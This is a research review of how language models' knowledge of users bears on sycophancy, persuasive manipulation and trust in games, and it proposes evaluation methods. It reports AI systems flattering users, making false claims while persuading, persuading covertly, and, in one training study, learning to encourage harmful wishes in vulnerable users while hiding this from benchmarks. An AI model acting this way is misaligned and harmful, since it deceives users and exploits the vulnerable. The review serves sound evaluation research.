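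When nobody knows the true answer, a researcher can replace it in the regression with the model's answer from a conversation that leaves out the user's view. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used a similar regression to study discrimination. They asked GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model to decide matters such as loan applications, with and without the applicant's race and gender. They then predicted each answer from race, gender and the answer the model gave without that information, and found that race and gender made a systematic difference.

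Telling a model to ignore information was a poor substitute for removing it. When GPT-4.1 was given race and gender, its answers differed from those it gave without them by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale. When Christian and Mazor told it to answer as it would have without that information, the difference grew to 9.24. In a separate test, giving models the answer of a copy that hadn't seen the user's opinion greatly reduced sycophancy, although some models occasionally overrode the copy's answer in the user's favor.

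### Thirty-eight students and two weeks of conversation

Jain and colleagues tested whether models mirror the views they have inferred. Their 38 participants, all students at US colleges, each sent an average of 90 messages to a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini over about two weeks. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini then each explained possible government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, once with a participant's conversations as context and once without. Participants rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their own political views. They also rated each model's description of those views from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), and the researchers assigned a 0 when a model declined to guess.

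The regression, leaving out its terms for topic, gender and political leaning, was:

match = baseline + b₁ × context + b₂ × context × understanding

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Context alone, b₁ (standard error) | 0.18 (0.23) | −0.04 (0.16) |
| Each point of understanding, b₂ (standard error) | 0.20 (0.08) | 0.12 (0.06) |

Adding the conversations made no clear difference by itself. But the explanations were closer to the participant's views with each additional point of understanding, so a very accurate description went with a rise of about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.25 for GPT-4.1 Mini. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants, and the 95% confidence intervals for b₂ run from about 0.05 to 0.36 for Claude and from 0.01 to 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

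The regression may also overstate mirroring, because it has no term for understanding in the explanations written without context. A participant who approves of most sensible text might rate both the description and the explanations highly, and this would appear as mirroring in the regression. The researchers also plotted how much each participant's rating changed between the two explanations of a topic, which removes the effect of a general tendency to rate highly. The change again tended to be more positive where the model understood the participant better. But the researchers did not assign understanding at random, and participants who revealed their politics may have differed from the others in other ways.

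General agreeableness followed a different pattern. Jain and colleagues gave five models ten personal dilemmas based on posts to a Reddit forum, whose members had judged each writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without context and the change in percentage points with each kind of context, with standard errors in parentheses.

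| Model | No context | Artificial conversations | Participant's conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6 (0.7) | +2.1 (2.7) | +32.7 (4.2) |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 (0.9) | +4.5 (2.0) | +16.4 (1.3) |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −8.8 (0.9) | +4.9 (3.5) | +2.8 (2.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 (1.3) | +11.7 (3.2) | +45.0 (2.7) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 (1.8) | +24.7 (3.3) | −6.3 (3.6) |

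The artificial conversations, which contained nothing about the participant, made three of the five models more agreeable. For GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini, the increase was about as large as with the participant's own conversations. In the two models for which the researchers measured it, how well the model understood someone's personality made no significant difference. These results fit a general shift toward agreement better than mirroring of a particular person.

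Memory profiles had the largest effects, but they came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may have caused much of the increase. The regressions behind the last two columns include gender and politics, so their figures strictly describe only the eight participants who were neither men nor liberal, although the adjustments for men and liberals weren't statistically significant. Jain and colleagues didn't test the models with another person's profile, so we can't tell from their results whether a profile's content matters.

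### Testing with someone else's profile

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, did include that control. The researchers wrote 3,298 test messages for 953 invented people. Each message was designed to get an assistant to endorse a false, harmful or distorted claim. The researchers put different material before the messages and sent them to 14 models. A language model then judged whether each response agreed when it should have objected. This grader matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 examples. In every disagreement, the grader marked the response as inappropriate agreement and the human majority did not.

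| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Profile of the person the message was written for | +6.97 | 6.5 to 7.4 |
| Profile of a very different person | +0.35 | −0.08 to 0.77 |
| Long conversation with the same person | +1.7 | 1.3 to 2.1 |
| Long conversation with a very different person | +2.2 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
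| Long conversation about math, science and coding | −1.5 | −1.8 to −1.1 |

The matched profile made all 14 models more sycophantic, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The mismatched profile controls for the effect of having any description of a person in the prompt. On average, only the matched profile raised agreement, so its content must matter.

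For conversations, fit with the user didn't matter in the same way. A stranger's conversation raised agreement slightly more than the user's own did. Conversations with about 10% personal text had about as much effect as those with 50%. Personal conversation of any kind seems to make these models more agreeable, much as artificial conversations did in the study by Jain and colleagues.

The matched profile may have increased agreement by making the user more credible, even if the tested model inferred nothing about the user's opinions. The model that wrote each message had used the matched profile to find a detail that would make disagreement awkward. One method was to stretch a person's expertise into an unrelated field, so a message written for a nurse might use her medical training to support a claim about investing. Her own profile would confirm that she is a nurse, while a mismatched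 profile might describe a truck driver and make the message look odd.

The researchers also picked strangers as different as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity, so this control can't separate knowledge of a person from knowledge of a group. A stricter test would use the profile of someone from the same group with different opinions. It would also use claims written before anyone had seen the profiles, and test each claim with some people who would accept it and others who would reject it. A rise in agreement only for the people who would accept the claim would be good evidence of mirroring.

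### Assuming that users want approval

An assistant can flatter everyone without knowing anything about them. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe what the writers of various messages wanted. For messages about personal conflicts and requests for advice, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions.

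To test whether models overestimate how often users want validation, the researchers showed people 48 messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance. When the message was addressed to another person, people thought the writer mainly wanted comfort or validation 94% of the time. When they imagined sending it to an AI system, they expected comfort or validation 58% of the time. For 50 posts from the Reddit forum, the figures were 68% and 54%. The models assumed that users wanted validation more often than people expected it from an AI, which is an elevation error.

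The size of the error is uncertain, because one group said what the writer was seeking and the other said what they would expect from an AI. Somebody might want comfort from a chatbot and not expect to get it. In a further test, the researchers asked both groups what the writer intended, and people again thought that writers wanted more information and practical help when the message was to an AI.

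Cheng and colleagues also changed the assumptions directly by editing the activations of two Llama models. Strengthening the assumption that a user was right or wanted emotional support made answers more validating, and weakening it made them less so. The effects on factual questions were much smaller. The researchers point out that the edits may instead have changed features of the language that go along with these assumptions.

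Correcting the belief may not be enough, because users do seem to like some agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. A version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 81.9% on a test of keeping to the truth when challenged on factual questions, against 59.6% for the ordinary model. Users found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other versions. But a version told to agree with almost everything, which scored 8.7%, got no better ratings than the ordinary model. A model would therefore be wrong to predict that agreeing more than the ordinary model does would bring more approval. Even a model that accurately predicts how much agreement users enjoy could still use that prediction to please them at the expense of the truth.

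Users also differ in how much approval they want, which is differential elevation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored how strongly each profile suggested a wish for agreement. When models saw the matched profile, they agreed no more with people who seemed to want agreement than with people who welcomed correction. The analysis was exploratory, and the messages came from the same profiles, but it provides no evidence that the models used the profiles to decide whom to please. The models agreed more when the message itself suggested that the user was closed to disagreement. Without any profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% for those messages and 14.0% for messages that invited disagreement.

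Training can also change how readily a model gives in to users without giving it any information about them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with graders that either favored or opposed values such as supportiveness and empathy. The rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% after training with graders that favored these values and 36.9% with graders that opposed them. The researchers had picked values likely to show such an effect, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

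### What the author hears and what the editor hears

If Ana asks an assistant to rate her essay and it gives 8 out of 10, the score could reflect flattery, general leniency or a good essay. To separate flattery from the other two, a researcher can ask the assistant to rate the same essay for someone with no stake in the answer, such as an editor who has never met Ana. The flattery gap is the score the assistant reports to the author minus the score it reports to the third party.

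Suppose the editor hears 6 and experts give the essay 5. Then:

8 − 5 = (6 − 5) + (8 − 6)

The assistant overrates the essay by 3 points for Ana. One point is leniency that everyone gets, and the other 2 are the flattery gap. Averaged over many essays, the gap is a difference between two elevations. The expert rating cancels out of this difference, so a researcher can measure flattery without knowing how good the essays are.

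The flattery gap avoids a problem with comparing models with people. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) warns that differences between models' answers and human ones may reflect broader misalignment rather than sycophancy. For example, an assistant that is equally lenient with everyone would look sycophantic next to a strict human teacher, but its flattery gap would be zero.

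Some existing tests come close to measuring this gap. Naveed and Fain used one by Sharma and colleagues, in which a model assesses the same piece of work after the user says they did or did not write it. According to Naveed and Fain, Sharma and colleagues found that models gave more favorable feedback when users claimed the work as their own. Syco-Bench, described in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), measures how much a model favors the user's idea over another person's. The ELEPHANT benchmark presents the same conflict from each side and counts how often a model tells both parties they did nothing wrong.

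A fair version of the test would describe the author in the same words in both versions, such as "a student named Ana". Otherwise the model might treat the author as a professional writer in one version and a beginner in the other. The test would also compare numerical ratings or decisions, because an assistant can reasonably word the same verdict more gently when addressing the author.

The average gap doesn't show why an assistant flatters. In the cover letter example, suppose all the assistants would tell a third party the true quality. The assistant that adds 1 for everyone has a gap of 1 for each user. The one that goes halfway to the user's view has gaps of 0.5, 2.5, −0.5 and 1.5, which also average 1. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask users to rate their own work and check whether the gap is larger for users who rate it more highly.

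### Views guessed from identity

A model may also mirror views that it has guessed from someone's identity. One common test can't detect this because it mixes identity with stated opinion. In this test, described in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), the user gives their background and core beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. In Naveed and Fain's study, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the user 71.7% of the time on one set of these questions, but the figure doesn't show whether the model responded to the beliefs or the background.

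Jain and colleagues found no significant effect of gender or political leaning on either kind of sycophancy, but with 38 participants, they could have missed a moderate one. For Claude's political explanations, the effect of context could plausibly have differed between liberals and others by anywhere from −0.8 to +0.2 points on the 4-point scale.

People whose opinions are unusual for their group would provide a better test. Suppose most students favor a four-day working week, but Ana, a student, opposes it. An assistant that mirrors Ana will lean against the idea, and one that relies on the group stereotype will lean toward it. A researcher can add the group's typical view to the truth and bias regression as a third influence, beside the facts and the user's own view. Since models often have more information about groups than about the individuals in them, the group's view may influence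 the assistant more than the user's own view does until the user has said a good deal.

### What to do with a good memory

Two benchmarks test how stored facts about a user affect an assistant's behavior. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models sets of memories, then asked questions that call for an objective answer. The median model failed 97.8% of the sycophancy tests by deferring to the user's stored beliefs or self-image.

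That figure doesn't describe ordinary use. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that would make models fail, and counted a test as failed if any of three attempts failed. A model that independently failed 72% of single attempts would also fail 97.8% of the tests. But sycophancy fell substantially when the researchers switched the memories off.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without memory on 1,700 questions. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26% to 61%, but more than half of the questions tested repetitiveness rather than sycophancy. On the questions built around a user's factual mistakes, which are more relevant here, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 without memory and 39 with a simple system that looks up past conversations.

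Deleting the memories would also remove their benefits. In PersistBench, supplying only memories that closely resembled the question reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory, such as a preference the user had mentioned, rose from 20% to 97%. Telling models to judge each memory's relevance, and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts, gave a better balance between the two kinds of failure.

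How much a user's view should affect an assistant's answer depends on the question. If Ana asks which of two jobs she would enjoy more, the right answer depends partly on her preferences, so ignoring them would make the answer worse. If she asks whether her cover letter contains errors, her opinion of the letter shouldn't change the answer. Accurate knowledge of Ana can still help, because an assistant that knows what she has misunderstood can correct it. If it knows that she fears failure, it can start with the errors that are easiest to fix, provided it tells her about all of them.

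## Which components matter for manipulation

Unlike a sycophantic assistant, which shifts its answers toward Ana's views, a persuasive assistant changes her views. Whether it manipulates her depends on how it changes them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites Gass and Seiter's definition of persuasion as intentional, non-coercive influence through symbols, usually language. A doctor who explains the risks of smoking and a swindler who invents a deadline both fit this definition, but only the swindler manipulates, because the deadline is a lie.

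The size of a change in opinion doesn't show whether manipulation caused it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both outcomes and process. Its efficacy measure covers changes in people's beliefs and behavior, and its propensity measure covers whether the model uses manipulative tactics. The best-known experiments with AI persuaders mainly measure outcomes, so they show how much a manipulator could influence people, but not how often models manipulate.

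### What a persuader can know

Cronbach's components apply to persuasion if messages replace items and the criterion is how far each message moves each person. The numbers in this invented example are points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Message with facts | Message with a story | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Ben | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Cy | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Message's average | 9 | 7 | 8 |

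- Stereotype accuracy is knowing what moves people on average. A persuader who has it sends everyone the facts and moves them by 9 points on average, instead of the 8 that random choices would achieve.
- Differential elevation concerns who is easily moved. A persuader who can reach only one person should pick Ana, but this knowledge doesn't help in choosing a message for her. It is also of no use to a persuader who can reach everyone anyway.
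- Differential accuracy is knowing which appeal moves whom. A persuader who has it sends Ana the story and the others the facts, which raises the average from 9 to 9.67.

Personalized persuasion depends mostly on differential accuracy. A persuader who picks messages by age or political party uses only the part of differential accuracy that concerns differences between groups.

### How much targeting adds

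Suppose messages A and B work equally well on average. For each person, let D be the effect of A minus the effect of B. D averages zero and has a standard deviation of t. The persuader predicts D for each person and sends whichever message the prediction favors. The correlation between the predictions and the true values of D is r.

Compared with a random choice, the right message gains half the size of D and the wrong one loses the same amount. If predictions and effects follow normal distributions, a person whose prediction is z standard deviations from zero has an expected D of r × t × z. The average size of z, ignoring its sign, is about 0.80. So:

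gain = ½ × 0.80 × r × t ≈ 0.4 × r × t

If r is 0.2, about the correlation that digital twins achieved on survey answers, and t is 5 points, targeting gains 0.4 points, and even perfect predictions would gain only 2 points.

Targeting helps even less if one message is better on average. If A is better by 1 point, the best use of the same predictions gains only 0.08 points over sending everyone A. Ignoring the averages and following only the individual predictions would do 0.1 points worse than sending everyone A. Stereotype accuracy can therefore help a persuader more than a weak ability to tell people apart.

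Having more messages to choose from raises the gain. With ten messages that are equally good on average, and the same accuracy about each, the gain would be about 1.1 points. A chatbot can write any number of variants, but nobody knows how well it can predict which variant will work on whom.

The value of t is also uncertain. Researchers can't observe D directly, because hearing one message affects how a person responds to the other. They could estimate t by giving people different kinds of appeal on many issues. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites several studies in which political messages had broadly similar effects on different groups, which suggests that t is often small.

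### Experiments with and without a profile

The largest test of personalization is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three studies involving 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers randomly chose whether a model received information about the person it was trying to persuade. In the simplest version, the model received the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. Other versions added nine facts, such as age, education and party, and used the data to train the model or to choose among its possible replies.

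Personalization increased the change in opinion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalization added more than 1 point. The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive, about five times as much as personalization added.

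The 0.43 points match the example above, but this doesn't confirm the example's values of r and t, because many other combinations of r and t give the same result and these models wrote their own arguments instead of choosing between two.

Conversations averaged seven turns, so a model without a profile could still learn about people from what they said, and the experiment measured what a profile adds to that. Even so, two strategies that depend on knowing the audience, drawing out the person's views before arguing and appealing to their core moral values, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

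In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people each had a short debate with either GPT-4 or another person on topics such as school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with these facts than when it was a person without them.

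That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates the effect of personalization. The odds were 49% higher with the facts, with a confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher. The original article called this difference statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) fixed a calculation error and reported that it was not (P = 0.07). The result is compatible with anything from no benefit to a large one.

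Most experiments are too small to detect a gain of 0.4 points. If opinions after a conversation have a standard deviation of 20 points once adjusted for people's earlier opinions, an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. A smaller study that finds no significant benefit can rule out a large effect of personalization, but not one of this size.

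### What mismatched profiles reveal

Two groups of researchers have compared messages tailored to the reader, to a different kind of person or to nobody in particular. Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four political issues, using participants' real attributes, false ones or none. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people charity appeals written for 24 demographic groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts people saw, and human writers wrote the rest. The last two rows come from the second of their two studies, which had 642 participants.

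| Outcome | Matched profile | No profile | Mismatched profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion change after a political message (points) | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |
| Rated persuasiveness of AI-written charity posts (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Share of bonus given per charity post, AI and human writers | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |

Someone who compared only matched and mismatched profiles would see an apparent benefit of personalization in every row. In the first two rows, however, the matched messages did no better than the untargeted ones. Messages for the wrong audience did worse, so a mismatched profile alone is a misleading baseline for the benefit of targeting. (In the first row, only the difference between no profile and a mismatched one was statistically significant.)

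Personalized posts had a small but real advantage over untargeted posts in donations, raising the average gift by about a quarter of a cent out of a ten-cent bonus. The first study, with 658 people, found no significant gain over untargeted posts.

The difference also appears in different places in the ratings and the donations. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) wisely treats perceived persuasiveness and actual attitude change as separate outcomes. By contrast, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* counts people as persuaded if they rate an ad above the midpoint of a perceived persuasiveness scale. On that measure, it estimates that going from the worst to the best match between an ad and a person's personality would persuade 11,405 more people in every 100,000. Starting from the median match, the estimate is 2,490.

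Other studies disagree on whether personalizing messages makes them more persuasive. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that ChatGPT's personalized messages had more influence than its non-personalized ones in seven sub-studies with 1,788 people in total. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, report that personality-targeted ads kept an advantage even when people saw a warning. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no evidence that targeted messages were more persuasive than a single generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agree that their own result doesn't rule out effective personalization by AI.

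Both experiments, like the sycophancy study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, used mismatched profiles of people with different demographics, so they can't show whether a model has any information about a person beyond their demographic group.

Personalization may also have effects that don't show up in a single message. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked models for advice on five consecutive days, and found that personalization changed how they sought advice and shared information. If personalization leads people to confide more, the assistant will have better evidence about them later.

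### How persuasive models are overall

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised donations by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

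The researchers varied who was persuading, not how much the persuader knew about the other person, so these results don't isolate the effect of personalization. They do suggest that AI's advantage may come from how many factual claims it makes. The AI system normally made about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and its 4-point lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

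Persuasive conversations may be rare in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. For eight weeks, one version looked for natural openings to argue against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for people in another group who had a single openly persuasive conversation.

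About 40% of the people who used the covert chatbot never saw it mention the topic. That only partly explains its small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive its arguments was still only 0.068. The covert chatbot usually made brief remarks in conversations about something else, while the open one argued at length.

This experiment doesn't isolate personalization either. The covert chatbot knew which side each user was on, but no version made the same arguments without that knowledge. Participants in every condition could also bring notes about their preferences from assistants they already used.

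### Harm to a few users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how a model could learn to treat a small group of users badly. The researchers trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as the temptation to use drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice. The other 2%, whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of their harmful wishes.

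The model learned from the feedback to encourage the vulnerable users and to behave properly with everyone else, though it was never instructed to manipulate anyone. It did the same when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible. Yet its scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change after the training.

An average can miss such behavior. If a model gives harmful advice in 90% of its conversations with the vulnerable 2%, and in no others, its overall rate is 1.8%, the same rate that a model making occasional mistakes with everybody could have. A standard benchmark may not detect even that 1.8%, because its questions may contain none of the personal details that trigger the behavior.

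An accuracy score can also hide the knowledge behind manipulative behavior. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. A model that gives every user a 2% chance of being vulnerable has a Brier score of 0.0196, while one that correctly classifies every user with certainty scores 0. Knowing exactly whom to exploit therefore improves the score by less than 0.02.

This experiment used only simulated users and models with at most 27 billion parameters, so it shows what such training can produce rather than how often deployed systems behave this way. There appears to be no direct follow-up with real users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) found more concerning chatbot behavior toward simulated users with mental-health vulnerabilities than toward simulated healthy adults with the same kinds of intent.

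The pattern also varies between products. According to exploratory results in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), GPT-4.1 asked people at high psychological risk fewer follow-up questions when they described distress about outside events. The companion app Replika asked such people more questions about inner distress and agreed with their beliefs less often.

Neither audit shows that a chatbot targeted anyone. A system can also harm vulnerable people by failing to notice that they are vulnerable. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its model had at times failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependence. Knowing who is easily influenced can help an assistant protect people or exploit them, so evaluators can't tell whether a high accuracy score is good or bad without checking how the assistant uses that knowledge.

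### Does low accuracy make manipulation harmless?

The experiments suggest that a profile usually adds little to a political argument that already works on most people. Models know very little about individuals, but the experiments do not show that this makes their attempts at manipulation fail.

An AI system can deceive people without having a profile of them. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. People heard more falsehoods when it was told to concentrate on information, though these may not have been what persuaded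 them, since telling another model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive.

Weak predictions can also find many vulnerable people. Suppose 20,000 of a million users are vulnerable, and a system flags 20,000 users with a correlation of only 0.20 between its flags and actual vulnerability. About 4,300 of the flags will be correct, eleven times as many as with random flagging. The targeting formula doesn't describe this case well, because it assumes normal distributions and counts only the average gain, which can be small even when a few people are severely harmed.

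The covert political chatbot was limited by how few openings it had, but that limit may not protect these users much. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night about loneliness or debt raises the sensitive subject unprompted.

The objection is strongest for a system that knows little about its users and has no incentive to influence them. It is much weaker for a system rewarded for users' approval, as in the 2024 experiment, because the system can learn during training to detect whatever signs of vulnerability the conversations contain.

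### What an evaluator should report

A single persuasion score combines the strength of a model's arguments with its knowledge of the audience, and doesn't show whether it used acceptable methods. An evaluator should report these results separately:

- The total effect on opinions and decisions, compared with a neutral conversation and measured again months later. The report should also say how often such conversations occur in normal use.
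- The gain from targeting, which is the effect with a matched profile minus the effect with no profile. A third condition should use the profile of a different person from the same demographic group.
- The accuracy of the model's predictions about what works on average, who will change their mind and which appeal will work on whom. The task in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) suggests a further check. The persuader either receives the other party's knowledge and values or has to infer them, so the difference in success shows how much poor inference costs.
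- The model's tactics, such as false claims, invented urgency or concealed aims, both with and without instructions to persuade.
- The rate of harmful behavior toward vulnerable users, separately from the overall average. Simulated users who differ only in signs of vulnerability allow a fair comparison without exposing real people to harm.

The public version can give the size of these differences without saying which appeals worked on which vulnerable people.

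Testing vulnerable users separately also takes far fewer conversations. If an evaluator finds no harmful replies in 300 independent conversations with vulnerable users, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of harmful replies to them is about 1%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample would need about 15,000 conversations to include 300 with vulnerable users.

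## Which components matter for cooperation between agents

In a stag hunt, two players choose at the same time between hunting stag and hunting hare. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Catching a stag takes two hunters, so each gets 4 if both hunt stag, and a player who hunts stag alone gets 0. If the other player hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average, which is more than the 3 from hunting hare when p is above 0.75.

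Suppose an agent meets many partners. Half always hunt stag, and the other half do so 60% of the time, so the true average is 80%. For now, nothing the agent does affects the partners' behavior.

| What the agent believes | What it hunts | Agent's average payoff | Partners' average payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every partner joins with chance 0.7 | Hare | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Every partner joins with chance 0.8 | Stag | 3.2 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
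| Each partner's true chance | Stag with the reliable half, hare with the rest | 3.5 | 2.6 | 6.1 |

Correcting the elevation error raises the agent's payoff by 0.2 and nearly doubles the pair's combined payoff. Knowing each partner raises the agent's payoff by another 0.3 but lowers the combined payoff by 0.9, because the agent no longer joins the less reliable partners, who hunt stag alone whenever they turn up. Better knowledge of individual partners can therefore benefit the agent while lowering the combined payoff.

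The size of an error is a poor guide to how much it lowers an agent's payoff. An agent that puts the average at 0.1 earns the same 3 as one that puts it at 0.7, since both hunt hare. Weak knowledge of individuals can also fail to raise the payoff. If the agent sorts partners into the two kinds correctly 60% of the time, those it labels unreliable still join 76% of the time, so it should hunt stag with everyone.

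Real partners respond to how an agent treats them. A partner who turns up to hunt stag and finds the agent hunting hare will probably join less often, while one who finds the agent there each time may become more reliable. Once both players respond to each other, "both hunt stag" and "both hunt hare" are each stable, since neither player gains by switching alone. Which outcome a pair reaches depends on what each player expects of the other.

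### Five things to know about a partner

Each component of accuracy has a different use in such a game:

- Elevation is general trust. It decides how an agent treats a partner it knows nothing about.
- Accuracy about targets, which Kenny calls generalized accuracy, helps in choosing partners. An agent that could pick only reliable hunters would earn 4 every time.
- Dyadic accuracy means knowing how a partner treats this particular agent. A hunter who joins almost everyone may avoid an agent that once left him alone with the stag.
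- Meta-accuracy means knowing what the partner expects. A reliable partner stays at home if he expects the agent to hunt hare, and an agent that knows this can make a promise or go first.
- Assumed similarity is the projection of the agent's own policy onto its partners.

A model that projects its own behavior onto people could easily misjudge them. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model cooperated in all 100 rounds and earned 300 points. People in an earlier experiment averaged 212 points with a fixed partner and 157 with changing partners. If the Qwen model expected people to play as it does, it would trust them too much.

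Partners can also choose whether to keep cooperating. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 301 people play one round of a coin-collecting game with an AI agent, then decide whether to play the next round with it or alone. People's impressions of the agent's warmth and competence predicted their choice better than their scores did. An agent that judged its appeal only by scores would often be wrong about who wanted to keep playing with it.

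### Training models to distrust their users

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, changed models' general trust and studied the effects. They began with 1,625 scenarios in which someone, such as a researcher reviewing a field, uses an AI assistant. From these, a language model wrote matched sets of news articles, policy briefs, forum threads and other documents. Each set kept the task the same but varied the users' main motive, which was helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own legitimate interests or just finishing the task. The researchers grouped the documents by motive and trained separate copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on the four collections, each with 12,358 documents. The prosocial models here are the copies trained on documents about helpful users, and the antisocial models are those trained on documents about exploitative users.

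To measure the new beliefs, Kumar and colleagues asked the models which account of users was true and what share of users had each motive. The answers moved toward the documents each model was trained on, and the models' estimates still differed from each other even when a message told them that their training had contained false information. On a 99-item questionnaire, the antisocial models rated the world in general as less good and less safe. The researchers also used unrelated facts about cities and translations to fit a probe that separated true from false statements in the original model. In each trained model, the probe scored the claims from that model's own documents as truer than the competing claims.

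A game measured trust by giving the model $10 and letting it choose how much to send to another player. The amount sent triples, and the other player may return some of it. When the models had no record of the other player, the prosocial ones predicted they would get more back than the antisocial ones did, and they sent more to people and to users of AI assistants. The table shows the average amounts sent after the models had seen ten past exchanges.

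| Other player | Record | Prosocial models | Antisocial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Generous | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| AI-assistant user | Generous | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Person | Exploitative | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Random device | Generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Random device | Exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The antisocial models sent almost nothing to an exploitative person but most of their money to a device with the same record. They therefore distrusted people specifically, rather than being reluctant to send money in general. Their distrust was strongest toward the group in the documents, so the training produced a group stereotype as well as an elevation effect.

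More trust was not always more accurate. The prosocial models sent $4.3 to a player who had exploited ten others and would probably keep the money. The models' stated expectations also didn't fully explain how much they sent. Both the prosocial and antisocial models predicted getting about $15 back from the AI-assistant user with a generous record, but the antisocial models sent less than half as much as the prosocial ones. In a repetition with another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the prosocial version sent a stranger more ($3.4 against $1.1) even though it predicted getting slightly less back.

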